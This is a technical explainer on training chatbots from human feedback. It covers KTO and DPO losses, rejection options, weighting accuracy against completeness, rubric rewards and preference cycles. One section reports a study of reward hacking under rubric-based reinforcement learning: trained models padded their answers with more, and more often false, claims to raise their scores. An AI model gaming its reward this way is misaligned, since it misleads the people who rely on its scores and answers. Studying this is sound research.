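Like DPO, KTO works without a separate reward model. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely a response is under the chatbot than under the starting model, and let z be the average of r over the chatbot's own responses. With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), the error is

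for a good response: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

for a bad response: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

β sets how quickly the error levels off, and the average z is the reference point. Training reduces the error by making good responses gain more probability than the chatbot's typical response and bad responses gain less.

A rater would mark both answers to the parent as bad, so KTO would train the model away from both, whereas DPO would train it to prefer the folk remedy. KTO would lose the information about which answer is worse, and this loss can be considerable. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and also compared the two. When the scores were equal, Wang and colleagues still found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of cases. A label with only two values would hide more such differences, because a rater who marks both responses as good records no preference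 between them.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. They also tested KTO on data with very few good responses, as a developer might have if raters rejected most of what they saw. After they discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest about 13 times the weight, a model with 7 billion parameters still did better than one trained with DPO.

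However, these experiments used preference data, and the researchers counted every winner as good and every loser as bad, which they call a naive assumption. The same conversion would label the folk remedy good, so the experiments contain the mistake that separate labels could prevent. KTO's advantage is also inconsistent. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B won 3.98% of its AlpacaEval 2 matches after KTO and 16.77% after DPO, though KTO was slightly ahead on another benchmark.

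### Letting the rater reject every response

Pairs labeled "neither valid" can be used in training instead of being discarded. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) does this with a discrete-choice model, which economists use when, for example, a shopper may leave without buying. The rater sees one or more responses and an outside option, which rejects them all.

In the model, each response has a score, random noise is added to represent the rater's inconsistency, and the rater picks whatever comes out highest. The outside option has a score too, which serves as the prompt's bar for an acceptable answer. The bar may be high for a factual question and low for a poem. Let R be a response's score minus the bar. With J responses, the probabilities are

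P(choose response i) = exp(Ri) / (1 + exp(R1) + … + exp(RJ))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R1) + … + exp(RJ))

The 1 in each denominator comes from the outside option, whose R is 0. Without the outside option, the 1 disappears, and for two responses the first formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

Shifting both scores now changes the prediction:

| R for the folk remedy and the adult dose | Ordinary comparison: folk remedy wins | With an outside option: folk remedy | Adult dose | Reject both |
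|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | 73% | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| 4 and 3 | 73% | 72% | 27% | 1% |

Developers can also estimate R from the labels, because R is the logarithm of how often raters choose a response divided by how often they reject every response. A positive R means that the response is acceptable.

This works only if the developer keeps the rejections. Rho and Lee show that changing the proportions of the labels biases the scores. If a developer discarded half the rejections and kept everything else, every score R would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, and a response that should score −0.5 would seem acceptable. Rho and Lee point out that the HelpSteer2-Preference team used its neither-valid label only to clean the data.

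Rho and Lee tested the idea in a simulation. A small language model continued movie reviews, and a program that detects positive and negative sentiment stood in for the raters, with random noise added to its choices. Rho and Lee trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices and counted how often it gave a positive score to an unacceptable response. There were 104 such false acceptances with one response per prompt and 210 when the system picked the best of 32, because each additional bad response gave the reward model another chance to overrate one.

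Rho and Lee then had the system generate responses in two batches of 16 and accept one only if it scored above 0.60 after the first batch or 0.75 after the second. False acceptances fell to 63, but the system rejected 548 acceptable responses, up from 74. Both results rely on the same kind of reward model, so the drop in false acceptances measures the effect of the stricter threshold. The outside option provides the zero point for setting a threshold.

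The formula can overestimate acceptance when many responses are similar. If ten responses each have an R of −1, it predicts that raters will accept one of them 79% of the time, compared with 27% for a single such response. A parent offered ten versions of the same folk remedy is unlikely to be that much more willing to accept one. Rho and Lee acknowledge that related responses require a more complex model of the noise.

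Human raters who can't decide between Responses A and B might also reject both to avoid the choice. Training would then lower both scores, although many users would be content with B. Restricting rejection to egregious failures, as the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines do, would make this less common, but a positive score would then mean only that a response is not egregiously bad.

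## Rating attributes separately and combining the ratings

A label that names a winner, or rejects both responses, leaves out the reason. A rater who prefers Response B in the rings question may care little about the astronomer's name or may not have noticed the mistake. Developers can record more by having raters score each response on several attributes and then combining the scores with a formula:

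1. Choose the attributes. Each should cover one kind of flaw, so that an omission lowers one score and an error lowers another.
2. Rate each response on each attribute, using a scale with a written description of every point.
3. Combine the ratings with a rule chosen before the ratings come in.
4. Ask for an overall preference as well, and compare it with the winner under the rule.

If the two verdicts in the last step differ, the rater may have overlooked an error when choosing, in which case the label should be corrected. The rater may also weigh the attributes differently from the formula, or care about something that no attribute covers, such as Response A's brevity. A missing attribute should be added to the list.

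### How the weight decides the rings question

Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 5 and agree on these ratings:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 2 |
| Response B | 3 | 5 |
| Response C | 5 | 5 |

Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on completeness. Then

total(A) = 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w

total(B) = 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

The totals for A and B are equal when 2 + 3w = 5 − 2w, where w is the weight on accuracy, which gives w = 0.6. B wins below that weight and A wins above it. The same weight follows from the rating differences, since B leads by 3 on completeness and A leads by 2 on accuracy, and 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. Response C scores 5 at every weight, so it beats both whenever both attributes have some weight.

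Now suppose that raters' weights range from 0.5 to 0.7:

| Weight on accuracy | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | A |

If the weights are spread evenly over this range, half the raters will choose A and half will choose B, even though they agree on every rating. Hiring more raters or checking more facts won't resolve the disagreement. A reward model trained only on their choices would learn a reward gap of about 0, whereas the separate ratings record how the two responses differ.

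The verdict is just as sensitive to the ratings. If raters gave B a 4 for accuracy, the turning point would move to 0.75 and everyone in the group would choose B. If they gave it a 2, the turning point would be 0.5 and almost everyone would choose A. A weight therefore means little until the developer defines each point on the scale.

The warfarin question shows that those descriptions need to cover whether accuracy depends on the number of false statements or on the harm they could do. The short response would again get 5 and 2. If the number matters, the full response might get 3 and 5, like B, because it too contains one false statement. If the harm matters, the full response would get 1 for accuracy. The turning point would then be 3/7, or about 0.43, and the short response would win for every weight in the group's range.

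Developers can also infer the weights from raters' choices. A rater who agrees with the ratings and chooses A must have a weight above 0.6, and choices on pairs where the preference switches at a different weight narrow the range. With enough pairs, a developer can find the weights that best predict the overall preferences. Those weights also reflect raters' oversights, so raters who miss errors will seem not to care about them.

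A single weight may also be the wrong goal if users have different priorities. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) represent each user's priorities as a direction in a space whose axes are two attributes, helpfulness and verbosity. They argue that training data cluster around average priorities, so chatbots serve users with unusual priorities less well. To address this, they generate responses for several nearby directions and pick the one that scores best under the user's own direction. On unusual preferences, this method beat repeated attempts at the user's exact direction in up to 69% of comparisons.

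The method assumes that similar priorities lead to similar scores. In a test on one dataset, turning the direction by 5 or 10 degrees left the scores almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But similar scores can still produce opposite verdicts on a differently flawed pair. Moving w from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the totals for A and B by at most 0.06 but reverses the winner.

### Rules other than a weighted sum

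Under a weighted sum, enough merit on one attribute can make up for any flaw on another. At w = 0.5, B's three extra points of completeness more than make up for its loss of two points of accuracy. Other rules for combining ratings restrict these trades.

An ordered rule compares responses on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie. With accuracy first, A wins by 5 to 3, and even a one-point lead in accuracy would outweigh any omission. Franzone and colleagues built their legal reward model on such a rule.

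On a five-point scale, a rule that compares accuracy first and uses completeness only to break ties gives the same verdicts as a weighted sum with a weight above 0.8 on accuracy and the rest on completeness. One point of accuracy then outweighs the largest possible lead in completeness, which is four points. On a scale from 1 to 100, the weight on accuracy would have to be above 0.99. Exact ties in accuracy would also be rare on that scale, so completeness would hardly ever affect the verdict. The rule therefore works better with coarse ratings, such as "no harmful error" and "harmful error".

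A threshold rule sets a minimum for one attribute and ranks the responses that reach it on another. If the minimum for accuracy is 3, both responses pass and B wins on completeness. If it is 4, B fails and A wins. This sharp boundary is the rule's weak point, because with a minimum of 4, a rater who hesitates between 3 and 4 for B's accuracy is also deciding which response wins. A developer can also set a minimum for completeness. If both minimums are 4, neither response passes, and the rater needs a label such as "neither valid".

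Dominance alone requires no weights or minimums, but it leaves A and B unranked.

| Rule | Verdict on A and B | Can completeness make up for an error? | Can accuracy make up for an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | B | Yes, point for point | Yes, point for point |
| Accuracy first, then completeness | A | Never | Always, with a lead of one point |
| Accuracy of at least 4, then completeness | A | Only if accuracy stays at 4 or above | Only if the other response falls below 4 |
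| Dominance | None | Never | Never |

Developers can also use different rules for different kinds of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' final evaluation instructions resemble a weighted sum for everyday prompts, where a much more helpful response could win despite a slight error, and an ordered rule for medicine and law.

### How HelpSteer2 divides the attributes

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented public dataset of separate attribute ratings. It contains two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three raters, from a pool of about 1,000 in the United States, scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity of language, and verbosity.

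The guidelines call the second scale "Correctness/Completeness". In shortened form, its levels are:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing false or misleading, and no necessary detail missing |
| 3 | A small amount missing, but nothing false or misleading |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information, perhaps with details missing |
| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
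| 0 | Completely incorrect |

B can't score above 2 because it contains a false name. A omits two of the three answers, so a rater would probably give it 1 or 2. If both get 2, no choice of weights can separate them later, even though their flaws are opposite. The scale also ranks accuracy above completeness, since a small omission leaves a response at 3 but a small falsehood lowers it to 2.

Checkboxes beside the scale separate the flaws. A rater would tick "Key information is missing" for A and "Contains incorrect information" for B. But the boxes don't show how serious a flaw is, and the team trained its reward models to predict only the five scores.

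To rank new responses, Wang and colleagues combined three of the predicted scores:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The developers chose these weights because they best separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 such pairs. The weights therefore reflect the benchmark's preferences, and the developers never had to state how much an error should count against a response. Correctness also counts twice, because helpfulness is an overall rating that already depends on it. The correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.943.

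Wang and colleagues take that correlation as a sign that correctness largely determines how helpful a coherent response is. It could also arise if raters let one overall impression guide both scores, which would fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that a confident tone leads raters to miss factual errors. In that case, the two scores would contain less independent information than they seem to.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters scored the two responses and then chose a winner, so Wang and colleagues could compare the scores with the choices. The preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. The main exceptions were among the roughly 27% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, where raters still agreed on a winner nearly half the time. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the scores differed but the raters' choices showed no overall preference.

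Raters chose the winner by four criteria in a fixed order of priority:

1. Instruction following, with the main instructions counting more than minor ones
2. Correctness
3. Formatting
4. Clarity

The guidelines for choosing between responses differ from those for rating the five attributes. Under the guidelines for choosing, leaving out part of an answer counts mainly as a failure to follow instructions, and following instructions takes priority over correctness. B therefore wins the rings question, even if A and B both got 2 on the combined scale. This difference may explain some of the mismatch between scores and choices.

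The extra attributes didn't improve the reward model overall. Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness alone and another to predict all five scores. The helpfulness model picked the preferred response slightly more often on RewardBench (93.0% versus 92.4%). It also produces a single number, so nobody has to choose weights. However, the five-score model did better on the hardest conversational pairs, which compare a great response with a good one (85.5% versus 84.2%). Those pairs resemble differently flawed pairs more than the easy pairs do, and the helpfulness model had its largest advantage on the easy pairs.

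Neither gap is strong evidence. Wang and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the best models now exceed 95% on RewardBench and that some of its pairs contain clues to which response is preferred. In the mathematics pairs, for example, the preferred response formats its final answer differently from the rejected one.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Scores and direct choices can lead to different winners even when both cover overall quality. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then treated the response with the higher score as the winner and checked it against the direct comparison. On 500 pairs, the two methods gave the same result only 40.6% of the time:

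| Result for the pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Same winner by both methods | 27.3% |
| Equal by both methods | 13.3% |
| Equal by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

So in most of the disagreements, one method produced a tie. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Ordinary disagreement between raters may explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between people on direct comparisons, giving half credit when only one side had called the pair equal. Scored the same way, the table shows 63.1% agreement between ratings and choices. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the format caused little more disagreement than changing the rater.

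The mismatches were concentrated in pairs of similar overall quality, as differently flawed pairs often are. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters settle such pairs by favoring one quality over another, but their evidence doesn't show which qualities count for more in each format. According to their abstract, people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy in direct comparisons. In the example they discuss, however, people comparing the pair preferred the denser response, and people scoring that response penalized its density.

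The evaluation format also affected how good the resulting systems looked. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on scores and on choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results directly with a reference answer, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the responses individually, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for scores. A developer who tests a system in only one format could therefore overestimate the advantage of collecting training labels in that format.

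In 1988, the psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described a more systematic source of disagreement, which they called the prominence effect. People give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they work out how much of one attribute would make up for having less of another. In one of their problems, the more expensive of two road safety programs would save more lives. Most people who had to choose picked that program. Other people saw the programs with one cost missing and filled in the cost that would make them equally good. Most of their answers implied a preference for the cheaper program.

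A rater can answer the same kind of question about the rings responses by saying how complete A would have to be to match B. Suppose the rater says 3. The improved A would then have a 5 for accuracy and a 3 for completeness, while B has a 3 and a 5, so their combined ratings are equal only if w = 0.5. At that weight, B scores 4.0 and the original A scores 3.5. But if the same rater considers accuracy more important, they may still choose A when comparing the two side by side.

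The effect therefore predicts that direct choices will favor accurate but incomplete answers more often than summed ratings do. Bansal and colleagues' study can't test this because its raters gave each response one overall score. A developer could test it by collecting attribute ratings, answers to the matching question and direct choices for the same pairs. If the results differ, the developer can't assume that either format shows the rater's real preference, and must decide which kind of judgment the chatbot should follow.

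### Setting the exchange rate in advance

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for one particular prompt, each worth a number of points. Its author decides how much an omission and an error cost before anyone sees the responses. A rubric for the rings question might read:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the four ringed planets and no others | +4 | 4 | 4 |
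| Credits Huygens with first describing the ring | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that Saturn's rings are mostly water ice | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Credits someone else | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 |

B wins as long as the penalty for the wrong name is less than 3. The penalty can also depend on the stakes of the prompt. In a rubric for the warfarin question, naming the painkillers could earn 4 points, naming the signs of bleeding 3, and giving correct advice about a missed dose 3, while recommending a double dose could lose 10. The short response would get 4 and the full response 4 + 3 − 10 = −3.

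OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses such rubrics to evaluate medical answers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. According to TechRound, a criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for misleading the user, and a model checks the answers.

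A model can average well on these rubrics and still fail badly in some cases. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance on HealthBench falls by a third in the worst case, and that models remain unreliable in emergencies.

Rubrics usually combine ratings by adding up the weighted scores on each criterion, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives as the general formula. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, adds a threshold based on "pitfalls", or failures to avoid. A response that commits one loses all the credit it earned on the other criteria. If the rings rubric treated the wrong name as a pitfall, B would score nothing and A would win. That rule seems right for the double dose of warfarin but excessive for Kepler.

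The wording of a criterion matters too. If the rubric gave 3 points for "says who first described the ring", B would earn them by naming Kepler. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses this by having the model that checks the response give three scores per criterion, including one for whether the response meets it and one for whether the evidence supports what the response says. The method also changes one fact in the prompt, such as a patient's age, to find which criteria depend on it.

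### Training directly on rubric scores

Developers increasingly use the rubric total directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without collecting pairwise labels to train a reward model. *RUBAS* (2026) cites 2025 studies that did this for medical and scientific reasoning, instruction following and long conversations.

The reported gains are real but often modest. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, and tested it on the other 81. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the paper also used those 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably inflates the gain. Responses also became a third shorter, so scores can rise without longer responses.

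Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum of points with a statistical model from educational testing. The model estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones, then infers a response's quality from which criteria the response meets. Their method scored an average of 1.7 points above a standard training method across four sets of tasks. The model assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is plausible for a list of facts that an answer should include, but less so when accuracy and completeness favor different responses.

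The most serious evidence against rubric rewards comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small open models on medical and science questions, with a rubric for each prompt and another model checking the criteria. Their formula for the reward is

(points for desired features present + points for undesired features absent) / all points

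Under the rings rubric, A would get (4 + 2) / 12 = 0.50 and B would get 7 / 12 = 0.58. For the warfarin question, the short response would get 14 / 20 = 0.70, the full response 0.35 and an empty reply 0.50, so an empty reply would score higher than one that gives dangerous advice.

The rubrics in the experiment had no negative points, although the formula allows them. Criteria that rewarded a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required the checker to verify a claim or confirm that something was absent carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

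Training raised the rubric scores, but the answers became worse in other ways. Three leading models compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. When they judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show what changed:

| Attribute | Change after training |
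|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues propose that this happens because a rubric's author can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. The author of the rings rubric might foresee that a response will credit the wrong astronomer, but not that it will add an invented date for the rings' formation. The invented date would then go unpenalized, because the rubric penalizes every omission but only the errors its author foresaw.

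The pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline. They also ran each training setup only once, and models did all the judging. But the result held in all four of their main runs, which covered two subjects and two checking models.

A better checker solved only part of the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker on medical questions, the share of newly earned points that the three leading models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, accounting for 36% of the wrongly awarded points, was giving full credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. A rubric author can reduce that risk by giving each fact its own criterion, as the rings rubric does for Huygens and the ice.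 For errors that no criterion covers, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria with penalties, changing the weights, or updating the rubric as the model's answers change during training.

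## When pairwise choices form a cycle

When raters compare responses two at a time, their choices can form a preference cycle, in which each response beats the next and the last beats the first. A rubric total or weighted sum prevents this by giving each response one number, which puts the responses in order.

### A cycle from the rings question

Suppose the rings question gets one more answer. Response D reads, in full: "The planets with rings are Saturn, Uranus and Neptune." It is a clear sentence, but it answers only the first question, and it leaves out Jupiter as if the list were complete. A rater ranks A, B and D on three attributes:

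| | Best | Middle | Worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | D | B | A has no error, D only implies something false about Jupiter, and B states a false name outright |
| Completeness | B | A | D | B answers three questions, A answers one, and D answers most of one |
| Clarity | D | B | A | D is one plain sentence, B takes three, and A doesn't show which question it answers |

The rater then prefers whichever response wins on more attributes:

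- B beats A on completeness and clarity.
- A beats D on accuracy and completeness.
- D beats B on accuracy and clarity.

Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. The rule allows this because it counts wins and ignores their size. B answers two more questions than D, yet the rule gives this lead no more weight than D's small lead in clarity. A weighted sum takes the size of each lead into account and can't produce a cycle.

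*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models, comparing them by how many of three measures each wins. The measures include accuracy, running time and output length on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Cycles were widespread when the rule combined accuracy with efficiency, but they were easy to find because an MMLU subject counted as cyclic if any three models formed a cycle on any three measures.

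### What Bradley-Terry training returns

To match the rater's choices, a reward model would need rB > rA, rA > rD and rD > rB. The first two inequalities imply rB > rD, which contradicts the third, so no scores can satisfy all three.

Training still produces scores when the choices form a cycle. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that it finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed ones, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. If the rater labels the three pairs equally often, A, B and D get the same score. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the rater had been guessing, even though the rater gave the same answer each time a pair came up.

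The result changes if one pair is more common. Suppose the dataset has twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The best fit then scores B about 0.84 above A, with D halfway between. It predicts that B beats D 60% of the time and that D beats A 60% of the time, but the rater always chose D over B and A over D. B scores highest only because the developer sampled its winning comparison more often.

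Equal scores leave the relative probabilities of A, B and D as they were in the starting model, while the unequal scores make the chatbot more likely to give B.

### Three sources of cycles

Raheja and Pochhi say cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons. This can happen within a single person, as Amos Tversky demonstrated in 1969 with a series of five gambles. Each gamble was shown as a wheel, with the chance of winning as the shaded part and the prize as a printed number. Across the series, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Neighboring wheels looked almost alike, so participants tended to choose the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, so there they tended to choose the better chance.

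Some participants repeated this cycle over many trials. Tversky had selected people who showed the tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment establishes that stable cycles exist but not how common they are.

A rater's choices among the rings responses could form the same kind of cycle. B beats A because A leaves two questions unanswered. A beats D because D's list is obviously missing Jupiter when the two lists are side by side. D beats B because the rater dislikes B's false name more than D's omission of the astronomer.

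Cycles can also arise when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters each care about a different attribute. The accuracy rater ranks the responses A, D, B; the completeness rater ranks them B, A, D; and the clarity rater ranks them D, B, A. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer A to D, and two prefer D to B. The majority labels therefore form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle after the French mathematician who described the paradox in 1785.

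Forced choices between incomparable responses can also produce cycles. A rater who finds no winner in any of the three pairs, but must name one each time, may choose arbitrarily. If each choice is random, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so the rater would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Such a cycle would result from the labeling format rather than the rater's preferences.

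### Telling the sources apart

One pass over three pairs can't separate these cases from ordinary mistakes. Repeated labels can, provided the developer records who gave them:

| What lies behind the choices | One rater's repeated labels | Majority of many raters |
|---|---|---|
| A rater who switches attributes | The same cycle each time | A cycle if others switch in the same way |
| Consistent raters with different priorities | No cycle | The same cycle each time |
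| Arbitrary picks | Near 50% on each pair | Near 50% on each pair |
| One ordering plus occasional mistakes | Occasional cycles in different directions | No cycle, given enough labels |

Suppose one rater labels each pair 30 times, with other work in between. A rater who picks at random would favor one response at least 20 times on about 10% of pairs. The chance that this happens on all three pairs and the preferences form a cycle is about 1 in 4,000, so a cycle that strong is very unlikely to be noise.

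If B beats A, A beats D and D beats B in 67% of comparisons each, labels without rater identities could come from either the three consistent raters above or many people who each choose with those probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise preferences alone can't identify different types of raters, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

A single rater's pooled choices, like a group's, can form a cycle even if each day's choices are consistent. This can happen if the rater's weight on accuracy varies from day to day, as in the model of Benavoli and colleagues. Labeling all three pairs in one sitting, and repeating the set later, helps distinguish this variation from switching attributes between pairs.

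Statisticians also test for cyclic preferences without requiring a full cycle. If each response has a single score and the noise is the same for every comparison, then

P(B beats D) ≥ the larger of P(B beats A) and P(A beats D)

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least 1/2. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. In the three-rater example, both are 67%, so B should beat D at least 67% of the time, but it does so only 33% of the time.

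Rates of 60%, 60% and 55% would also violate the condition, although B still beats D. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that preferences can have a cyclic component without forming a cycle. A cycle appears only when this component outweighs the part that single scores can represent. Counting complete cycles will therefore miss some cases that the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly.

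### How often people produce cycles

Many preference datasets can't show cycles. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and HelpSteer2, for example, has only two. The InstructGPT pairs came from rankings, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle.

Measurements from outside chatbot training give a rough idea of how often cycles occur. For *TASTE* (2026), ten professional designers compared images made by four AI systems on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. For each criterion, five designers compared all six pairs for each of 80 prompts. The released data contain no cycles by individual designers. The majority choices of the five formed cycles in 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for designers ranking at random. Using the same method on older data, the researchers found cycles in 11% of samples of sushi preferences and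 15% of samples of film ratings.

The researchers conclude that the designers shared a weak common ordering and weren't divided into factions, because they expect factions to produce more cycles than random ranking. The evidence supports some common ordering, but the conclusion about factions is too strong. If 60% of raters share one ordering and 40% share the opposite one, the majority choice always matches the larger group's ordering, so no cycle appears. The absence of individual cycles is also weak evidence, because designers continued until their ranking was settled, which encourages consistency.

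Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This holds for any model that gives each response one score, not just the Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that in any longer cycle, some three of the responses form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough to tell whether a cycle exists.

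Three responses can be ranked in six ways. In a simulation, about 6% of the ways of dividing raters among those rankings produced a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided there are at least three raters.

This result is less of a problem for reward models than it sounds. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so a cycle somewhere among them can be likely even if almost all triples are consistent. The theorem also assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random, with no response too strongly favored over any other. Response C doesn't fit that assumption because it answers all three parts correctly, so most raters would prefer it to A, B and D. A reward model can learn to score C highest even though it can't order the other three correctly.

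A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority vote. Liu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely to exist as responses are added. With three raters, the probability falls roughly as 1 divided by the square root of the number of responses. This decline is more plausible for poems or opinions, where many responses are about equally good, than for questions with a correct answer.

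### Models with several orderings

Models used as raters also produce cycles, and researchers have usually treated these cycles as noise around a single ordering. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that explanation on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

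In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large for any single ordering plus noise to explain. They remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

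Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several orderings, each consistent by itself. For each comparison, the model in effect draws ordering k with probability πk and chooses according to its scores θk. With probability αk it instead picks at random, which allows for models that say they can't choose. The probability that item i beats item j is

P(i beats j) = Σk πk × [αk/2 + (1 − αk) × σ(θik − θjk)]

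where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. With one ordering and no random picks, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With three equally likely orderings that match the accuracy, completeness and clarity raters, it can reproduce the cycle of A, B and D.

The researchers withheld some pairs from training and predicted the models' choices on them. The mixture matched or beat the single-ordering models in most cases, with the largest gains on traffic dilemmas and half-lives. The mixture's better fit is therefore unlikely to be due only to its extra parameters.

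The mixture also separated groups in human data on the traffic dilemmas, showing minority views that a single ranking would have hidden. One ordering, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and a third had the remaining 15%.

However, an ordering need not represent a set of values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest US city, so the model was confused about a fact. A model rater could likewise accept Kepler in some comparisons and reject him in others. Looking up the name would fix this, even though the rater's verdicts on Response B would seem to reflect two sets of priorities.

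Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related comparisons could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings. Their items were also short and fixed, unlike chatbot responses. The most useful finding for a developer who uses a model as a rater is that a single verdict may come from any of the orderings, and averaging many verdicts can produce a ranking that matches none of those orderings.

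### Scoring the pair instead of each response

A preference model can avoid the problem because it takes both responses as input and returns the probability that one beats the other. Its predictions don't have to be consistent across pairs. However, it needs more computation, since comparing 64 responses with one another means evaluating 2,016 pairs, while a reward model computes 64 scores.

The general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keeps most of that efficiency. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, ai and bi, and the score for a pair is

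s(i, j) = ai × bj − bi × aj

P(i preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(i, j)))

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities still add up to 1. If b is 1 for every response, s becomes the ordinary reward gap, ai − aj, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

With suitable numbers, the rings cycle fits easily:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Response B | 1 | 0 |
| Response A | −0.5 | 0.87 |
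| Response D | −0.5 | −0.87 |

B's score against A is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which gives a 70% probability that B is preferred. A's score against D and D's score against B are also 0.87. On a graph, the three responses lie evenly around a circle, and each beats the next one in the same direction.

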